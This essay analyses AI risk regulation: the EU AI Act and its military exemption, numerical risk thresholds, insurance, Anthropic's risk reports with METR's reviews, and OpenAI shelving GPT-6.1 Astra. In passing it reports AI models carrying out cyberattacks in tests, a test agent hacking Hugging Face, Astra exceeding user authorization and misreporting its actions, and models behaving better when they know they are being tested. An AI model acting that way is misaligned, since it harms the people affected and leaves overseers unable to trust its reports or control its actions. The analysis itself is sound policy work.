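Most of the AI Act is product-safety law. Legislators adopted it under the EU's power to create common rules for its internal market, and it usually determines whether a company may sell a product. Guo and Zhang found that the most influential terms in European AI texts, judged by their links to other prominent terms, are "conformity assessment", "notified body" (an approved outside inspector) and "quality management". They describe "high risk" in these texts as a legal trigger that starts the regulatory process. Riskification in Corry's sense would also change the society at risk. For example, an employer that buys a certified recruitment program has met a legal requirement but may not have changed how it hires.

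The rules on systemic risk fit Corry's definition better. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is the kind of condition Corry describes, and developers must monitor it throughout the model's life, even if no attacker has appeared. The Code's safety margins also make sense only as a precaution.

But most of the companies under these rules are American, so the EU is asking another country's industry to make much of the sacrifice. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Few people in Washington saw the law as neutral and technical, even though Europeans had written it in terms of risk and had not named the United States as a threat.

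The Act's definition of risk also suits accidents better than attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a system fails, because accidents follow fairly stable patterns. Security engineers plan for the worst case, because an attacker looks for the weakest point. If users would trigger a fault by accident one time in a million, an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. Qi and colleagues therefore want risk management to include both kinds of expertise. A company that tested a model only on ordinary users' questions could truthfully report a tiny failure rate and still be selling a model that is useful to criminals. The EU has partly allowed for this by requiring developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests, in which people try to make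 a model misbehave.

### The exemption for armies and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The legislators give two reasons in *Recital 24*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and military operations come under public international law. The second reason is weaker because governments have not agreed on specific rules for military AI. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without adopting a treaty.

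The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on its technology. According to the end of the same recital, reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX, even a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. For example, the Act severely limits how police may use live facial recognition in a public square, but an intelligence service could use the same software there subject only to national law and human rights courts.

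A state can therefore manage commercial AI as a risk and treat its own systems as security assets. The Council of Europe's convention also lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, although those activities must respect international law and democratic institutions. The Biden administration made a similar division in October 2024, when it issued separate rules for security agencies that prohibited some uses. Such internal rules can be strict, but the government that wants the tools also writes the rules and can change them.

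The Act would probably not exist without its exemption for military and national security uses, because France and other governments were determined to keep control of their armed forces and intelligence services. Governments excluded nuclear weapons from the safety conventions after Chernobyl for similar reasons. Separating civilian from military uses works less well for AI, because the same model can answer customers' questions and plan a cyberattack. A general model that a company sells to both the public and an army still has to meet the civilian rules. But a company that judged a model too dangerous to release could probably supply it to a European defense ministry outside the Act. A rival government deciding whether to slow its own AI development would pay more attention to that model than to certificates for recruitment software.

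### A rising floor or a paper exercise

Supporters of risk-based law can point out that a common vocabulary is starting to spread. The dangers in the Paris Call, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, largely match those the Commission uses to enforce the Act, and the Chinese framework also includes loss of control. Reporting duties give regulators information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to help it judge what they report. Officials who have seen evidence from inside a laboratory can better argue for a stricter rule later.

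The rules can also become stricter without a new treaty. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and legislators have extended the prohibitions to sexual deepfakes. Legislators can also weaken the rules, and the law that banned sexual deepfakes also postponed the high-risk duties.

The main criticism of risk categories is that they replace political choice with compliance. Citizens might reasonably debate whether employers should let software reject job applicants, but once recruitment is on the high-risk list, the debate moves to whether the supplier has filed the right documents. The experts who met in Vienna after Chernobyl left out the same kind of question. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that private standards bodies would end up making many of the important decisions. The criticism does not apply to the bans,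 because legislators had to decide in public that compliance could not make those practices acceptable.

Guo and Zhang object that shared words hide incompatible systems. The influential terms in American texts are areas of life such as education, employment and finance, where agencies manage AI's effects separately. In Chinese texts they concern generated content and how to label it. When assessing a chatbot's "risk", a European inspector might examine its documentation and a Chinese inspector its answers on political topics, so each could pass a model that the other would reject. Agreement on narrower subjects is still possible. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU has had a similar duty since August 2026. Each side has its own reasons to want people to recognize synthetic images, and labels cost developers very little, so the rules match fairly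 well even though the two systems have little in common.

### What developers have given up

Risk-based AI law has so far mainly required frontier developers to do paperwork and testing and to give up some confidentiality. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a minor source, reports no formal enforcement of the Act's bans by mid-2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, and no developer has publicly withdrawn a model because of them. The ban on sexual deepfakes takes a whole product away from some companies, but most of them are small and few people will defend them. The G7 code has not visibly stopped anyone from releasing a model, and the Paris Call is too recent to judge.

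European privacy regulators have disrupted AI companies' business more. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. OpenAI restored access after adding privacy notices and age checks. In 2024 Meta released new models that could process images, but not in Europe, where it said regulation was unpredictable. A company can lose customers because of a market access rule without its research slowing down.

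The clearest delay happened in China, where the technology company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, after the new rules on generative AI had taken effect and regulators had approved it. Baidu lost more than five months while ChatGPT was gaining users abroad. It accepted the delay because the government could close the service. The government insisted on approval mainly because it feared a chatbot's answers about politics. Chinese officials were willing to hold back a national champion in an international race for the sake of political control, which is a security motive.

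## Numerical limits for a danger nobody can measure

Under the EU's Code of Practice, AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable and can describe that level in words, whereas insurers and nuclear regulators use numbers. A shared numerical limit would be a calm way to restrict AI, since two governments could adopt it without accusing each other of anything. But setting it would require estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

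### How insurers and reactor regulators use numbers

Actuaries calculate an insurer's expected loss by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. If one house in 1,000 burns down each year and rebuilding costs $300,000, the expected loss is $300 per house per year. The insurer charges somewhat more to cover expenses, profit and the chance of a bad year. A single fire could ruin an insurer with ten customers, but an insurer with a million customers can expect about 1,000 fires a year, and the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that.

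This works because there are records of many past fires, and because a house fire in one city rarely causes one in another. Floods are harder to insure because a single flood can damage every house in a valley at once.

Meltdowns are too rare for this method, so nuclear engineers estimate their probability from the failure records of a plant's parts. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the main cooling system and its backup each fail to start one time in 100, a meltdown by this route should happen once in ten million years. Engineers add up the probabilities of thousands of such sequences. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after an accident there should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For everyday use, the commission's staff translated this into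 a goal of serious damage to a reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

People can compare such a goal with experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down (one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Fukushima also showed how the multiplication can go wrong, because the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once and their failures were therefore not independent. For this reason, regulators also require safety margins and several layers of protection, whatever the calculated odds.

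### One in a thousand or one in a million

Suppose a company's AI systems could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Some experts put the annual probability at one in 1,000 and others at one in a million. The company could buy a safeguard costing $100 million a year that halves the probability, and an insurer would charge 50% more than the expected loss.

| | One in 1,000 a year | One in a million a year |
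|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Insurance premium | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million |
| Yearly value of halving the probability | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Buy the safeguard for $100 million a year? | Yes, easily | No, by a wide margin |

The safeguard pays for itself if the probability is above one in 5,000. A manager who can't choose between the experts could weight each group's estimate by the chance that it is right, though that chance is also a guess. The manager should then buy the safeguard if the pessimists have more than about a one in five chance of being right.

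Waiting ten years would do little to settle the matter, because the chance of no catastrophe in that time is 99% if the pessimists are right and 99.999% if the optimists are. A statistician would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to reject the pessimists' estimate with the usual 95% confidence, but AI systems change within months.

The premiums in the table are also too low for any real insurer. The catastrophe could happen in the first year, so the insurer would need access to $1 trillion. If investors wanted 2% a year for putting that money at risk, this alone would cost $20 billion a year, many times either premium.

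In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Catastrophic harm from AI is probably a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody can attach a defensible probability to an outcome.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below it. A few weeks later, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two ways of setting such a limit. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and specifies the protection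 its developer must then have in place.

Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds, though much harder to apply, because testers can observe what a model does but not the probability of an attack. They advised companies to use risk thresholds when choosing capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In their view, regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

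In established risk management, people set the criteria for acceptable risk before they identify and analyze the risks, compare them with the criteria and reduce them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that safety practices at frontier developers often fit this process badly or may even undermine it. Some of the problems it lists exist because the science is unsettled, and others because people don't carry out what they already agree on. Governments could fix the second kind with a common rule, but not the first.

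Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is dangerous because models could start improving faster than people can make them safe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the time before AI helped. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point, but was less confident than before. One reason, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that its best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show how much better a new one is. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that Anthropic had also revised this threshold, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report in February.

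Crossing a threshold doesn't always stop a release. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI #181*, OpenAI put its model Astra in "Critical", its highest category for cybersecurity danger, and Astra remained on track for wide release. Under OpenAI's framework, the categories are mainly used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Companies can also change what they promise to do at the threshold. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control from the third version of its safety policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company needed the change for flexibility and listed costly safety steps it had taken, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these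 steps were expensive. But a limit that a company can lift when it becomes too expensive is not a safety margin in Corry's sense.

### What 272 experts' percentages mean

When there are no records, researchers can ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers before revising their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method to survey 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate stays above 10% for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

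"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in damage, which single hurricanes have caused in the United States, and the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The 10% is therefore not the chance of human extinction, or even of mass death.

It is also an average, which can hide disagreement. If nine experts said 1% and one said 91%, the average would be 10%, although none of them believed it. The 18 risks also can't simply be combined. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they all depended on the same few causes, it could be as low as 10%.

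The MIT researchers point out that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. That is about 2% a year, some 200 times the American goal for the frequency of reactor core damage. But engineers can use failure records to estimate whether a reactor meets its goal, whereas the MIT figure is a summary of opinions. A company ordered to stop because of that figure would object on those grounds.

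Experts can disagree about such numbers even after long discussion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with excellent general records put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate barely changed either estimate. The disagreement would matter less if governments applied the standards of nuclear regulators. Even the lower figure is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the chance of core damage that American regulators aim to allow at one power station, and extinction would kill everyone.

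### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so the policies they sell help show which AI dangers anyone can price. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by chatbots and other tools that work badly. These failures are frequent and mostly small, so insurers can collect data on them.

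Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that harmed thousands of customers at once. As with floods, many claims could arrive together, because most of those customers would be using one of a few models.

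After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers similarly decided that they could not insure terrorism. Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, concluded that private insurance cannot cover modern catastrophes. Aradau and van Munster reply that insurers soon found ways back into the market, such as passing part of the risk to investors, and that each company judges from its own finances how much risk it can bear, even when the science is uncertain. In 2002 Congress promised to share the losses for a few years until the private market recovered, and it has kept renewing the arrangement.

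American nuclear power has depended on a similar arrangement since 1957. Plant owners must buy private insurance and share the cost of an accident anywhere in the industry up to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens beyond that. The law let companies build reactors that nobody would fully insure, but it also spared them part of the cost of a disaster. Governments could offer AI developers the same protection in return for inspections, or reduce the cost of precautions in other ways. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe makes payment impossible.

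So far the insurers' caution has had little effect on developers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, and a lack of insurance did not slow either company down.

### Checking a claim of "low" risk

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. SiliconANGLE links the change to incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

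Anthropic based its rating on a chain of claims whose likelihood it expressed in words. It judged that a model was "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and that tests have missed. It also judged that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these words to mean 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance that a model is badly misaligned and the safeguards would fail. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, which is 15 times as high. Climate scientists avoid some of this confusion by publishing the probability that each phrase stands for.

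METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

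Their agreement therefore won't last long. If the risk was low because the models could not do enough damage, it will rise as models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even people who see private data can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold. In its *Independent Assessment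 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it could help other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR (2026) found a more basic problem in Anthropic's February report. The company's argument relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own later tests and the lack of any public sign that the model was automating whole fields of research. Anthropic revised the argument after the review, so outside checking can improve these documents.

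However, an outsider can't check whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anybody build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, and that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Anyone calculating the risk during that period would have used the failure rate of filters that were not running on those conversations.

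A foreign government would learn even less than METR did. Anthropic removed evidence to keep it from competitors, which include Chinese companies. A claim of low risk would reassure Beijing only if Chinese inspectors could see roughly what Anthropic will not show to other American companies.

### From incalculable danger to pre-emption

Governments still have to decide what to do about dangers that nobody can calculate. Aradau and van Munster borrow the French philosopher François Ewald's idea of a "double infinity", in which the possible damage is catastrophic and irreversible and its likelihood is beyond calculation. They argue that governments then add precaution to their older methods. Under the logic of precaution, no level of risk is acceptable, and officials plan for the worst case. Suspects have to prove that they are harmless, and the chance of irreparable damage justifies acting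 before there is evidence.

This logic came from German environmental law in the 1970s, and it had very different effects in counterterrorism. Investigators found nothing that had marked out the men who bombed London in 2005, which gave the authorities a reason to watch everyone. Britain held terrorism suspects indefinitely on evidence that would not have convicted them. In 2004 Tony Blair defended the invasion of Iraq by asking whether people would rather he had ignored uncertain intelligence and hoped for the best. Beck had expected incalculable dangers to lead to slow public deliberation, but here they gave leaders more freedom to act quickly on their own judgment.

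A government could easily reason about a rival's AI in the same way. Because it can't calculate the chance that a foreign laboratory will produce a decisive weapon, it imagines the worst and asks the rival to prove that no secret project exists. The rival could never fully prove this, so a government that ordered attacks on data centers would see them as a precaution.

Defenders of riskification can reply that precaution doesn't have to work as it did in the war on terror, when emergency powers put the burden of proof on people and allowed their detention. Ordinary law requires drug companies to prove that a product is safe before selling it. If every developer, including a government's own, had to show that a model was safe before using it, precaution would burden developers at home without giving a reason to attack anyone.

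Defenders of riskification can add that it needs safety margins, not exact odds. An engineer can overbuild a bridge without knowing the probability that an unusually heavy truck will cross it. This is a strong reply, but the engineer can weigh trucks, while AI developers can judge how close they are to danger only from their tests, and some of the best tests have saturated. Unlike a bridge under a test load, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

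Choosing the size of the margin is also difficult. Cass Sunstein has long argued that strict precaution forbids everything, because inaction is risky too. A government that blocks a model may also block medicines the model would have helped discover. But Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably plan for the worst case when an outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can assign it a probability, and avoiding it would not cost too much. The company in the example could buy its safeguard on these grounds, since $100 million a year is little compared with $1 trillion. Pausing development of its best model for a year would cost far more, and without a probability the company cannot show its shareholders that the pause is worth the cost.

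### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorized and whether it reported its own actions honestly.

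OpenAI made this decision by comparing two sets of test results against a standard it already had, without having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This supports the argument that margins can work without such estimates. But comparison with the previous model is a weak standard, because if that model was unsafe, an equally unsafe successor would pass.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help, despite fierce competition. The loss was fairly small because customers still had new models to buy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, followed by the Sol and Luna models, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

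The company also had reasons beyond its safety rule. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent under testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that in August OpenAI announced it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Another such incident would have been very embarrassing. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so in this case safety and sales favored much the same decision.

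For these reasons the episode provides little evidence of what states would do. A government that gave up a model useful for cyberattacks could not count on a replacement within weeks, and might never find out whether its rival had done the same. A defense ministry might well reject a model that exceeded its authorized limits, because that would make the model less useful to the ministry, but it would not have this reason to reject an obedient model that was dangerous to everyone else.

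A company can also use a model that it decides not to sell. Anthropic has no plans to release its Model 2, but its own staff use it heavily to write software and produce training data for other models. That internal use would matter much more to a government worried about a rival's progress than what customers can buy, and OpenAI's announcement concerned only the release.
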